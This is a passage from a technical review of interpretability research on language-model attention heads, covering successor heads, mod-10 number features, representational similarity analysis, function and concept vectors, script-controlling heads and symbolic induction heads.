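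In some failures, the head gave the right value in the wrong format. For example, III combined with "1" gave "Fourth" instead of "4". In others, both the value and the format were wrong, such as when III combined with "January" gave "CS". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model has a shared code for position, but much weaker evidence that the head relies only on that code.

The head's errors apparently came from the recombined vectors, not from Roman numerals as such. Successor heads in many models, including every Pythia model tested, incremented ordinary Roman numerals well, though the original Llama-7B did poorly.

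### Mod-10 features

To find out what the position code consists of, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each internal vector from a small number of features. For each numeral, they removed one feature at a time and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numerals with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals in each last-digit group, such as 3, 13, 23, ..., 93, shared the group's most common feature. The researchers call these the mod-10 features, f₀ to f₉, because the last digit is the remainder after division by 10.

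Such a feature could concern either format or content, because the 2 in 32 is both a written character and a property of the number. To separate the two, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of numerals from 0 to 500, then applied it to items that contain no digits. It was right on 94 of 102 number words, ordinals, months, days and Roman numerals, including variants in spacing and capitals. "Twelve" and "second" contain no written 2, so the probe must be using more than the character.

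The eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", V, X and XV. Two of the Roman numerals are again single letters. The months suggest a more basic limit, since January and November (months 1 and 11) have the same last digit, as do February and December (2 and 12). f₁ behaved like November, and f₂ behaved like February and not December. Base ten suits numerals but is an odd way to represent twelve months, so the code may have come from numerals and spread to the other sequences.

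The features also affect what the head writes. When the researchers subtracted a suitable amount of f₅ from the vector for "fifth" and added the same amount of f₇, the head promoted "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head promotes items later than the next one more strongly than earlier items. In the twenties, about two thirds of these downward edits gave a result ten too high.

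The edits did not work at all for days or letters. The same head increments both digits and days, but it can't be using only the mod-10 features for both. Success on several formats therefore does not show that a head uses one format-independent method.

Later research supports the idea of a periodic code for numbers but makes it harder to assume that any particular head can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in transformers, recurrent networks and classical word embeddings. A linear classifier could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from only some of these systems. A head's OV circuit is also linear, so it would have the same difficulty. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like structure in the number embeddings of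 many open models, but OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern.

The name "successor head" also describes only part of what these heads do. In ordinary text, head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B helps complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager". It can also promote a later item that isn't the next one, or copy an earlier token. Still, in all 64 numbered lists that the researchers collected, it made the largest direct contribution of any head to the correct next number.

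### Head 9.1 and the format of its answer

Head 9.1 of GPT-2 Small, which attends to the latest item in a sequence, is the most instructive case for format. Lan and colleagues also used the output of the first MLP, but they scored the head differently, counting an item as a success if its successor was among the five tokens with the highest logits in the whole vocabulary. Head 9.1 scored 87.37% for numerals from 1 to 97 and 90.63% for number words, compared with averages of 3.29% and 2.97% over all heads. It often promotes the current number too, with a copying score of 59%.

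From these two scores, the head seems to treat digits and words alike. Its highest-ranked tokens give a different picture, especially when the three scoring rules are applied to the same outputs:

| Input | Three highest tokens | Successor beats the rest of its own sequence | Successor beats items of every kind | Successor in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 79, 80, 81 | yes | yes | yes |
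| six | seventh, eighth, seven | yes | no | yes |
| August | ighth, eighth, ninth | not known | no | no |

Given the digit input, the head produces digits. Given "six", it advances the number but produces the ordinals "seventh" and "eighth" before "seven". Given "August", it produces ordinals rather than months: "eighth", which matches August's position in the year, and "ninth", which advances it (the fragment "ighth" is presumably also part of "eighth"). For both "six" and "August", the output keeps information about the value but changes the format.

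The next ordinal appeared in the top five for only 31.25% of month inputs, so the result is less regular than the example suggests. Head 9.1 was still the only one in the model that produced the next ordinal from a month.

The "not known" in the table matters because percentages from different studies can be compared only if the scoring rules match. Lan and colleagues report that head 9.1 does not seem to output months, but "September" could still rank above the other eleven months. The head would then pass Gould and colleagues' test on August even though nothing it writes looks like a month.

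For a test of format, it makes more sense to record value and format separately. The experimenter takes the highest-ranked ordinal item of any kind and checks whether it has the next value and whether it has the input's format. The item 78 passes both checks, while "six" has the right value but the wrong format. Averaging the results of each check over a whole sequence would show whether a head increments only digits, increments items in general and keeps their format, or turns everything into ordinals.

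Removing 9.1 makes GPT-2 Small worse at continuing a sequence of months, but the model does continue it with months, so some other component must supply the month's name. The most likely candidate is MLP 9, which comes right after the head in the same layer. Lan and colleagues decoded the residual stream layer by layer and found that, for most prompts, the correct next item became the model's prediction only after MLP 9. They suggest that this MLP does most of the incrementing, while 9.1 may boost the answer or act as a backup. If so, the MLP may convert the ordinals that 9.1 writes into the required format, but no one has tested this directly.

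The corresponding head in Llama-2-7B, 20.17, has a successor score of 33.3%, compared with an average of 0.46%. Only twelve of that model's 1,024 heads promote the next item at all. Head 20.17's lower score does not necessarily make it less important, since the model could increment mainly in its MLPs.

### Whether other notations give the head something to use

A head can write the same thing for two notations only if the notations share a code. The probe in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that covered both decimals and scientific notation was trained on both, so it could have learned a compromise that suits both instead of a shared code. Transfer to a notation absent from training is better evidence. When the researchers trained a probe on decimals and tested it on scientific notation, its R² (the share of variance it explains) fell to 0.56, and in the other direction it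 fell to 0.34. Gould and colleagues' mod-10 probe passed this kind of transfer test.

A model may represent numbers in different notations the same way but not use that shared representation. In seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probes (classifiers trained on the models' internal states) identified the larger of two numbers in different notations with 93.5 to 98.9% accuracy. When asked the same question in words, the models were right only 50 to 70% of the time. The researchers note that probing does not reveal how a model uses a representation, which is a reason to apply the head's own matrices as well as training a probe.

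A model's representation of a number also reflects how the number is written. Marjieh and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to predict how far apart two numbers are in value. Its output correlated at 0.92 with that distance, but also at 0.39 with the number of character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other. Some overlap between the two measures is unavoidable, but the model's answers also confuse them. When asked to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a three-digit target, the model picked the one with similar digits and the wrong value 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

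Some of the best evidence for shared processing comes from MLPs. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared the neurons that three Llama-3 models use for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. These versions differ mostly in prompt format, not token format. They took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

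Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from that circuit's state. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Neurons in late layers of a successful run may already contain the answer, and inserting an answer would correct the output whatever had caused the failure. The neurons' roles also varied by format. On average, only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same set of functional families in all three formats, although the sets overlapped well above chance. The study does not establish whether the attention heads that bring the numbers to these neurons are equally unaffected by format.

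With rare numeral scripts, models seem to fail between recognizing a numeral and calculating with it. The four large models that Reddy and colleagues tested converted numerals from other scripts into ordinary digits with average accuracies of 77 to 92%, but did far worse at arithmetic in those scripts. Listing which digit each symbol stood for helped most, while naming the script did not help. A head test in such a script should therefore use the same prompt with and without that list. If the head responds only when the list is present, it can handle the value once the model has worked it out.

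Common notations cause much less trouble. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight systems on 1,000 pairs of problems that differed only in whether a number from 2 to 12 appeared as a digit or a word. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The Qwen and Mistral systems scored 6 to 9 points lower with fractions than with decimals, and scientific notation lowered the scores of the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B by about 10 and 11 points. The drop for scientific notation first appeared much larger in every system, mostly because the scoring program did not accept answers written with "× 10". Digits and small number words are therefore the safest pair for a first test of a head in a current model. If a head increments 7 but not "seven", the model's inability to read the word is unlikely to be the reason.

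## Comparing a head's outputs when the same task is posed in different formats

An experimenter can test a successor head by giving it 7 and "seven" and comparing the tokens it promotes. Other heads carry information about a whole task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Their outputs might represent opposites in general, or only opposites in one layout and language. To find out, researchers pose the same task in several formats and compare each head's outputs.

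These studies vary the prompt format or the language, so "format" here is broader than notation. The results don't show how a head treats "3" and "three", but the method would also work for that comparison.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare patterns of brain activity. It doesn't require anyone to interpret the numbers in a head's output. It only measures which prompts give the head similar outputs, and whether those prompts share a given property. For one head, the procedure is:

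1. Write prompts for several relations, such as antonyms and plurals, each in several formats.
2. Run every prompt and record the head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Call the output for prompt i vᵢ.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, vᵢ · vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖). It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal).
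4. Build a design matrix for each property. In the same-concept matrix, a pair gets a 1 if both prompts use the same relation and a 0 otherwise. The same-format matrix works the same way for format.
5. Correlate the similarities with each design matrix, counting each pair once. Spearman's ρ is the usual choice because it compares rankings, so the exact size of the similarities doesn't matter.

Suppose there are two relations (antonym and plural) and two formats (open-ended and multiple-choice), with one prompt for each combination. Four prompts make six pairs. The similarities here are invented:

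| Pair | Same concept | Same format | Format-driven head | Concept-driven head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Plural open, plural choice | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Plural open, antonym choice | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

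For the concept-driven head, the two same-concept pairs have the highest similarities, so they get ranks 6 and 5. In the design matrix, the two 1s tie and each get rank 5.5, while the four 0s each get 2.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.83. Repeating this for the other columns gives:

| Head | Concept score | Format score |
|---|---|---|
| Format-driven | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Concept-driven | 0.83 | −0.41 |

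With one prompt per combination of relation and format, two prompts with the same relation always differ in format, so a head can't score high on both properties. The negative score therefore doesn't mean the head avoids format.

The maximum score here is 0.83, because the design matrix contains ties and the similarities do not. With many prompts, the maximum is about √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of pairs marked 1. The maximum therefore differs between properties, so a concept score of 0.5 may be stronger than a format score of 0.6.

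Researchers can build a design matrix for any property of a prompt, and Pinier and colleagues add one for the set of symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies RSA to patterns such as ABA. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) keeps the token fixed and changes its role.

### Function-vector heads and concept-vector heads

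The largest test of this kind on verbal relations is *Causality ≠ Invariance*. Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They posed each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for 1,050 in total. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

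The researchers ranked every head by activation patching and by RSA with the same-concept matrix. The first ranking identifies the function-vector heads, which do most to restore the right answer, and the second identifies the concept-vector heads. Summing the outputs of the top few heads in each ranking produces a function vector and a concept vector, respectively.

Function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, their mean cosine similarity within a format was 0.90, while function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still showed some grouping by format, with a mean similarity of 0.55. In all four models, concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower format scores than function vectors.

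The format score covers only the type of question, so an English and a French open-ended prompt count as having the same format. A head could therefore be sensitive to language without it affecting the format score. By the formula above, the maximum concept score for these prompts is about 0.60 and the maximum format score is about 0.86.

The concept score also gives credit for similarity within a single format, because about a third of the same-concept pairs share a format and language. A head could represent "antonym in multiple choice" and "antonym in open-ended English" in unrelated ways and still score well on those pairs. An experimenter could exclude them to measure only what carries over between formats.

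Unlike the other prompts, multiple-choice prompts require the model to answer with a letter, so function vectors might group by the kind of answer rather than by layout. To check, the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the word itself. The function vectors still grouped by format. However, the prompts also differed in the number of examples, with five in the open-ended prompts and three in the multiple-choice prompts.

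The top five heads of the two kinds do not overlap in any of the four models. This is weak evidence of separation, because Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and two random lists of five would almost never overlap either. But the two top-100 lists share 28 heads in that model, where chance would give about 10, and 6 in the 70B model, where chance would give about 2. So a head that ranks high on one measure is more likely than average to rank fairly high on the other. Few heads had a measurable effect in the patching test, so the order further down the patching ranking may not mean much.

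### Steering a model with each kind of vector

RSA can't show whether the model uses what a head represents, so Opiełka and colleagues tested whether adding the vectors to the residual stream changes the answer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the last token in some layer, v is the function vector or concept vector, and α sets v's strength.

The test prompts are ambiguous. The first examples pair English words with their antonyms, the next ones translate English words into French, and then comes a new word, such as "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B continues with the translation. It gives a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then add an antonym vector taken from separate prompts. These are the largest changes in probability, in percentage points:

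| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works best when the prompts it comes from have the same format as the test prompt. It promotes the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", when it comes from French prompts, and the bracket that precedes an answer letter when it comes from multiple-choice prompts. The concept vector promotes "sweet" each time, though less strongly when it comes from multiple-choice prompts.

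Results for the other relations and models were less consistent but mostly followed this pattern. Function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, and concept vectors gave smaller gains that varied less with the source. In every model, steering with concept vectors from different formats also produced smaller differences in the full next-token probabilities than steering with function vectors did.

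In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer toward French almost as much as those from French prompts, so the vectors may carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language. But concept vectors from English prompts steered the model toward Spanish antonyms when the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish. If they had carried "English antonym", the answers should have been in English.

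However, concept vectors do little when the prompt contains no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a task that is already present and to be poor at starting one. The experiments also used vectors at 10 or 15 times their usual size. The model can evidently respond to the signal at that strength, but this doesn't show that it normally relies on it. The researchers suggest that concept-vector heads might detect the task for function-vector heads to carry out, or might belong to a separate backup mechanism. Pinier and colleagues later tested 17 models and found that removing concept-vector heads harmed performance on pattern problems, but less than removing function-vector heads did.

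Steering can also raise accuracy without making the model do the intended task. A forum post, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors for shifting a month forward by k months in Llama-3.2-3B. Some came from examples that used only September to December. Vectors from separate halves of those prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and adding them raised accuracy from 8% to 26%. Yet 95% of the answers were a month next to the one in the question, whatever k was. Average accuracy rose because a neighbouring month is the right answer when k is 1 or 11. This result covers one model and one family of tasks, but experimenters can easily check for the problem by also counting the answers that the most likely alternative task would give. The "salty" table allows a similar check because it shows the promoted tokens.

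### Dissimilar outputs can still share information

Function-vector heads might seem to depend on format because the patching test compares prompts in the same format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore copied head outputs from clean prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another, for all six combinations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the five heads with the largest effects always included at least one of the original top five function-vector heads, and usually three or four. They never included a top concept-vector head.

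Copying the strongest head's output from French to English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41, and copying from multiple-choice to English open-ended prompts raised it by 0.23. For copying into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was only 0.02, so the head rankings for those two combinations are not very informative.

The figure of 0.23 is still puzzling. If a function-vector head's outputs in the two formats are nearly orthogonal, it's not obvious why an output from one should help in the other. A possible explanation is that cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest part of a vector. Suppose that each output is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, and that all the different parts are at right angles. Then:

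- Two outputs with the same format and different relations have a similarity of 9/10, or 0.90.
- Two outputs with the same relation and different formats have a similarity of 1/10, or 0.10.

These lengths are invented, but they reproduce the reported within-format similarity of 0.90. The outputs look almost unrelated even though the relation part is identical in every format.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept should be detectable through cosine similarity. They looked separately at three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and found that the heads' outputs grouped by relation within multiple choice but were nearly orthogonal between formats. The example also predicts this result, so the evidence shows that function vectors contain a great deal of format information, but not that they lack a relation signal common to all formats.

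One way to test this is to subtract each format's average output from the outputs in that format and compute the similarities again. In the example, this removes the format part completely, and outputs for the same relation then match perfectly. For some comparisons, Pinier and colleagues instead compute the similarities between a head's outputs separately for multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, then correlate the two sets. A head can score well on this measure if the similarities between problems follow the same pattern within each format, even if its outputs in one format are orthogonal to those in the other.

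*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives more direct evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a vector does. The study took function vectors from eight wordings of each of 12 tasks and tested them on the other wordings. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors had an accuracy of 74% both on their own wording and on the others. Across six models, task identity explained 40 to 59% of the variation in how well vectors transferred, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

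Nadaf's function vectors are differences between whole residual streams, whereas Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of selected heads. The wordings also differ much less than an open-ended question differs from a multiple-choice one. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding about multiple choice, but it is evidence against using similarity in place of an intervention.

### Instructions instead of examples

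All three formats in *Causality ≠ Invariance* teach the task through examples. A bigger change is to describe the task in words, such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) selected the top 20 function-vector heads for each prompting method. The two lists shared seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is well above chance (less than one head for the 8B model), but most of the heads were different. Selecting function-vector heads using only examples may therefore miss many of the heads that matter when the prompt gives instructions.

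Some heads seem to produce a stable output across formats and also affect the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded head outputs into tokens and looked for words that name the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. When the task is to name a product's manufacturer, it promotes "companies". On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for both kinds of prompt.

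Yang and colleagues then copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task did not. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

A head qualifies if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. This rule is quite loose, which may help explain the high overlap, but it does not explain why the outputs have similar effects. Yang and colleagues report that these heads differ from function-vector heads, so the split between stable heads and influential heads may partly reflect the two methods that Opiełka and colleagues used to choose them. Their RSA ranking also favours heads that separate all seven relations, and they acknowledge that it could miss a head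 that specializes in one.

### "Next" and "previous"

An earlier study by the same team, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), is closer to the question of number sequences. The team built concept vectors from the top three heads in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. For verbal relations, the average similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Antonym vectors from French prompts steered the model about as well as those from English prompts, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The stronger multiple-choice result in the "salty" example may therefore depend on the details of the method.

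The 2025 study also looked for heads that represent "next" and "previous", and found none that did so consistently. The best head had a concept score of 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations. The 70B model still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly, so it must have been using something other than heads of this kind.

This is only weak evidence against successor heads that work in several notations, because the test was much broader than that. One set of prompts mixed days, months, letters, digits and number words. The other two asked which letter or word came just before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row. A head could increment 3, "three" and March in the same way but play no part in finding a word next to an asterisk. Because the familiar lists were all in one set, the score is a poor measure of whether "next" looks the same for digits and number words.

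A narrower test would use two relations, "next" and "previous", and write the numbers as digits, number words or Roman numerals. The answers need to be balanced across the relations, so that 6, for example, is sometimes the number after 5 and sometimes the number before 7. Otherwise, a head that writes the answer could look as if it represents the relation. The experimenter could then use design matrices for relation, notation and answer to see which of the three best explains the head's outputs.

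In the 70B model, concept vectors grouped by surface features when the prompt had only one example, and more by relation when it had two or more. A head tested with one example may therefore look more dependent on format than it would with five. The vectors could also represent the right relation when the model gave the wrong answer, which is another reason not to treat a high concept score as evidence that the model is using the information.

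### Heads that control the script

Some heads affect the format of the answer. A Hindi sentence can be written in Devanagari or Latin letters without changing its meaning. Script is part of token format, so changing the script is more like changing 3 to "three" than changing an open-ended question to a multiple-choice one.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ran models on 50 sentences, each written in both Latin and Devanagari script. They copied each head's output at the last token from the run on one version into the run on the other, then measured how far this shifted the model's preference between tokens in the two scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads in the later layers had large effects when the output came from the Devanagari version. Copying outputs from the Latin version had smaller effects and involved many more heads.

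The researchers then patched the top five heads (20.18, 24.1, 26.7, 30.20 and 30.23) while the model wrote answers to 70 new prompts:

| Change of script | Patching at the first token only | Patching at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Patching five random heads never changed the script. When Gurgurov and colleagues supplied outputs from sentences in five other languages, the heads found with Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most of those languages, including Russian and Greek, so the selected heads are not specific to Hindi. The results were weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because the function is spread across more heads.

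Patching at every token repeatedly inserts a signal from a run in the other script. This shows that these heads can impose a script, a stronger claim than RSA could support, but not that the model needs them. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top ten heads with zeros, only 20% of the Devanagari answers switched to Latin letters, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce Devanagari. The experiment also doesn't show which tokens the heads attend to.

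The same method could separate notation from value in a number sequence. Suppose the model is continuing "2 3 4", and the experimenter replaces a head's output with its output on "six seven eight". If the answer changes from "5" to "five", the head controls the notation. If the answer changes to "9", the head carries the value, and if the answer changes to "nine", the head carries both. In GPT-2 Small, a version with months might also help locate the components that turn the ordinals written by head 9.1 into month names, if the experimenter patches MLPs as well as heads.

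## Giving the same token different roles in a pattern

Every number has a notation and a value, so number prompts are a poor way to study heads that respond to an item's abstract role, the place it fills in a pattern. Researchers use patterns of arbitrary tokens instead. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this example:

> iac ^ ilege ^ iac
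>
> ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
>
> ks ^ ixe ^

The first two lines follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". If they were "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "ixe". The tokens are random, and apart from the separator no token appears in more than one line. Nothing about the spelling or meaning of "ks" makes it a better answer than "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B answers correctly 95% of the time after two examples.

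### Changing the role or changing the token

A correct answer requires both a role (the next item is an A) and a token (the A in this line is "ks"). To find out which of these a head carries, the researchers patch its output between two kinds of prompt pair. With the separators left out, they are:

| Pair | Prompt that receives the output | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Role changes, answer stays | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → ks |
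| Rule stays, tokens swap | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks → ixe |

In the role pair, "iac" ends the first example in both prompts, and "ks" is the right answer to both. But "iac" is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. If a head's output encodes only the token, copying that output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the model should start to apply ABB to "ks ixe" and favour "ixe".

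The prompts in the token pair instead use different tokens in the same ABA pattern, so an output that carries only the role is the same in both. An output that carries the token to be written should change the answer from "ks" to "ixe".

The causal mediation score measures how far the copying moves the model toward the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For these prompts it is

s = [ℓ\*(ixe) − ℓ\*(ks)] − [ℓ(ixe) − ℓ(ks)]

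where ℓ is a token's logit in the ordinary run and ℓ\* is its logit after patching. Suppose that "ks" has a logit of 14 and "ixe" 11, and that patching one head changes them to 13 and 12. The gap goes from −3 to −1, so the score is 2, although the model still answers "ks". A score of 1 multiplies the odds of "ixe" over "ks" by about 2.7. With two examples in the prompt, no single head in Llama 3.1 70B scored much above 1.

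In the role pair, the distance between the repeated tokens changes along with the role. The earlier copy of the last item is four tokens back in "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" but two tokens back in "ilege ^ iac ^ iac". A head that recorded only this distance would therefore get the same score as one that recorded the role. Varying the number of separators between items would distinguish the two kinds of head.

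### Three kinds of head in Llama 3.1 70B

The patching results point to three stages. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* identify the role of the last item in each example. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the role of the missing item. In late layers, *retrieval heads* retrieve the token with that role in the unfinished line.

The researchers also used RSA to compare each part of a head with two predictions, one in which prompts are similar when they share a role and one in which they are similar when they share a token. The correlations were:

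| Head | Query, role | Query, token | Output, role | Output, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | tested differently | tested differently | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Patching the role pair at the last item of each example identifies the symbol abstraction heads. From that item, they attend to the earlier copy of the same token, which is the first item in ABA and the second in ABB. Their queries are more similar between examples that share a token than between examples that share a role, while the reverse is true of their outputs. These heads therefore seem to find a matching token and output the role that the match implies, although their attention alone would suggest that they are duplicate-token heads.

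Patching the same pair at the end of the prompt identifies the symbolic induction heads. At the final separator, these heads attend to the last item of each example ("iac" and "ptest" in the prompt above). They output a role, but they seem to find it mostly by its position in the example, whereas an ordinary induction head finds a token by what came before it. The researchers tested this with four-item patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, in which an item's position and the role before it don't always coincide. The heads' queries and keys matched position better (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) than the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

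Retrieval heads respond to the token pair at the end of the prompt. They attend from the final separator to "ks" under ABA and to "ixe" under ABB. Their queries encode the role and their outputs encode the token, which is roughly the reverse of what symbol abstraction heads do.

Both kinds of role-writing head keep some information about the token. The researchers therefore trained a linear decoder to read the role from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts that shared no tokens with the training prompts. It was right more than 98% of the time for both kinds, so part of the output represents the role in the same way whatever the token is.

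The role signal was also weaker when the model answered wrongly. The correlation with role fell from 0.63 on correct answers to 0.49 on errors for symbolic induction heads, and from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads. This suggests that more of the errors arise in predicting the next role than in reading the examples, though correlations can't establish this.

The researchers tested 13 models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had heads of all three kinds and were almost always right after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 Small, the source of most of the evidence on number sequences, is therefore a poor model for finding heads that respond to roles.

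### How symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary ones

At the final "^", an ordinary token induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "^" and copies them: "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". Only "ixe" is in the unfinished line, and it is the wrong answer. A symbolic induction head would also attend to "iac" and "ptest", but its output would be different.

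*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms* concludes that separate sets of heads perform symbolic induction and literal copying. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that literal copying might be a special case of a more general algorithm, in which an induction head matches items that are similar at some higher level and copies when the text repeats exactly. If so, heads with a high symbolic induction score should also have a high prefix-matching score, but the two scores correlated at only 0.11 across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B.

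That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence for it. Most of the model's 5,120 heads do neither job, so a correlation over all of them could be low even if a few heads did both. The pattern-matching head that Olsson and colleagues found, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94, shows that such heads can exist. Counting how many heads rank near the top on both scores would be a better test.

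The symbolic induction score correlates much more strongly, at 0.86, with the score that researchers use to select function-vector heads, so the two methods seem to pick out largely the same heads. This overlap is compatible with the finding that function vectors for verbal relations depend heavily on prompt format, because every prompt in the ABA test has the same layout. A head can respond the same way whichever tokens fill a pattern and still depend on the prompt's layout.

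### Training models to use roles or tokens

These results come from models that were already trained, so they don't explain why the heads developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on a simpler version of the task, with one example and no separators. Given "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the model has to write "ks".

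Their main measure, the flip rate, tests whether the model has a representation of the role that works for any token and affects the answer. The procedure is:

1. Run 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In each layer, average the residual stream at the third token. This gives a vector e_A for ABA, where the third token is an A, and a vector e_B for ABB, where it is a B.
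2. Take a new ABA prompt and change the residual stream z at the third token to z − e_A + e_B in every layer at once. For an ABB prompt, do the reverse.
3. Count a flip if the model now gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires.

The flip rate is the proportion of test prompts that flip. The tokens in the prompt stay the same throughout, so a model that relies only on token identity has no reason to change its answer. The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

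| What varied in training | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that always kept one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Training prompts, with 10,000 tokens | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |

When every token kept one role, the model could learn which tokens belonged to the A group. If the third token was in that group, the model could copy the first token of the query without comparing the items in the example. On new prompts that kept the same groups (first row), accuracy was near its maximum at every level of bias. Models that used roles and models that used token identity were equally accurate, so their answers on these prompts did not show which method they used.

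The fully biased model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the two groups were swapped at test time, so that tokens that had always been A appeared as B. Models with much larger vocabularies succeeded even when every token had kept one role in training, perhaps because learning the role of each of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning to compare two items. A fixed link between token and role therefore makes a shortcut possible, but models don't always learn it.

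The table compares two rules with ten, but the patterns also differ in length. The two rules are ABA and ABB, while the ten are patterns of five items, such as ABCBA and AABBA. Training on just two of the longer patterns would separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of rules. The models trained on only 200 prompts are also weak evidence about shortcuts, because they failed on new prompts altogether.

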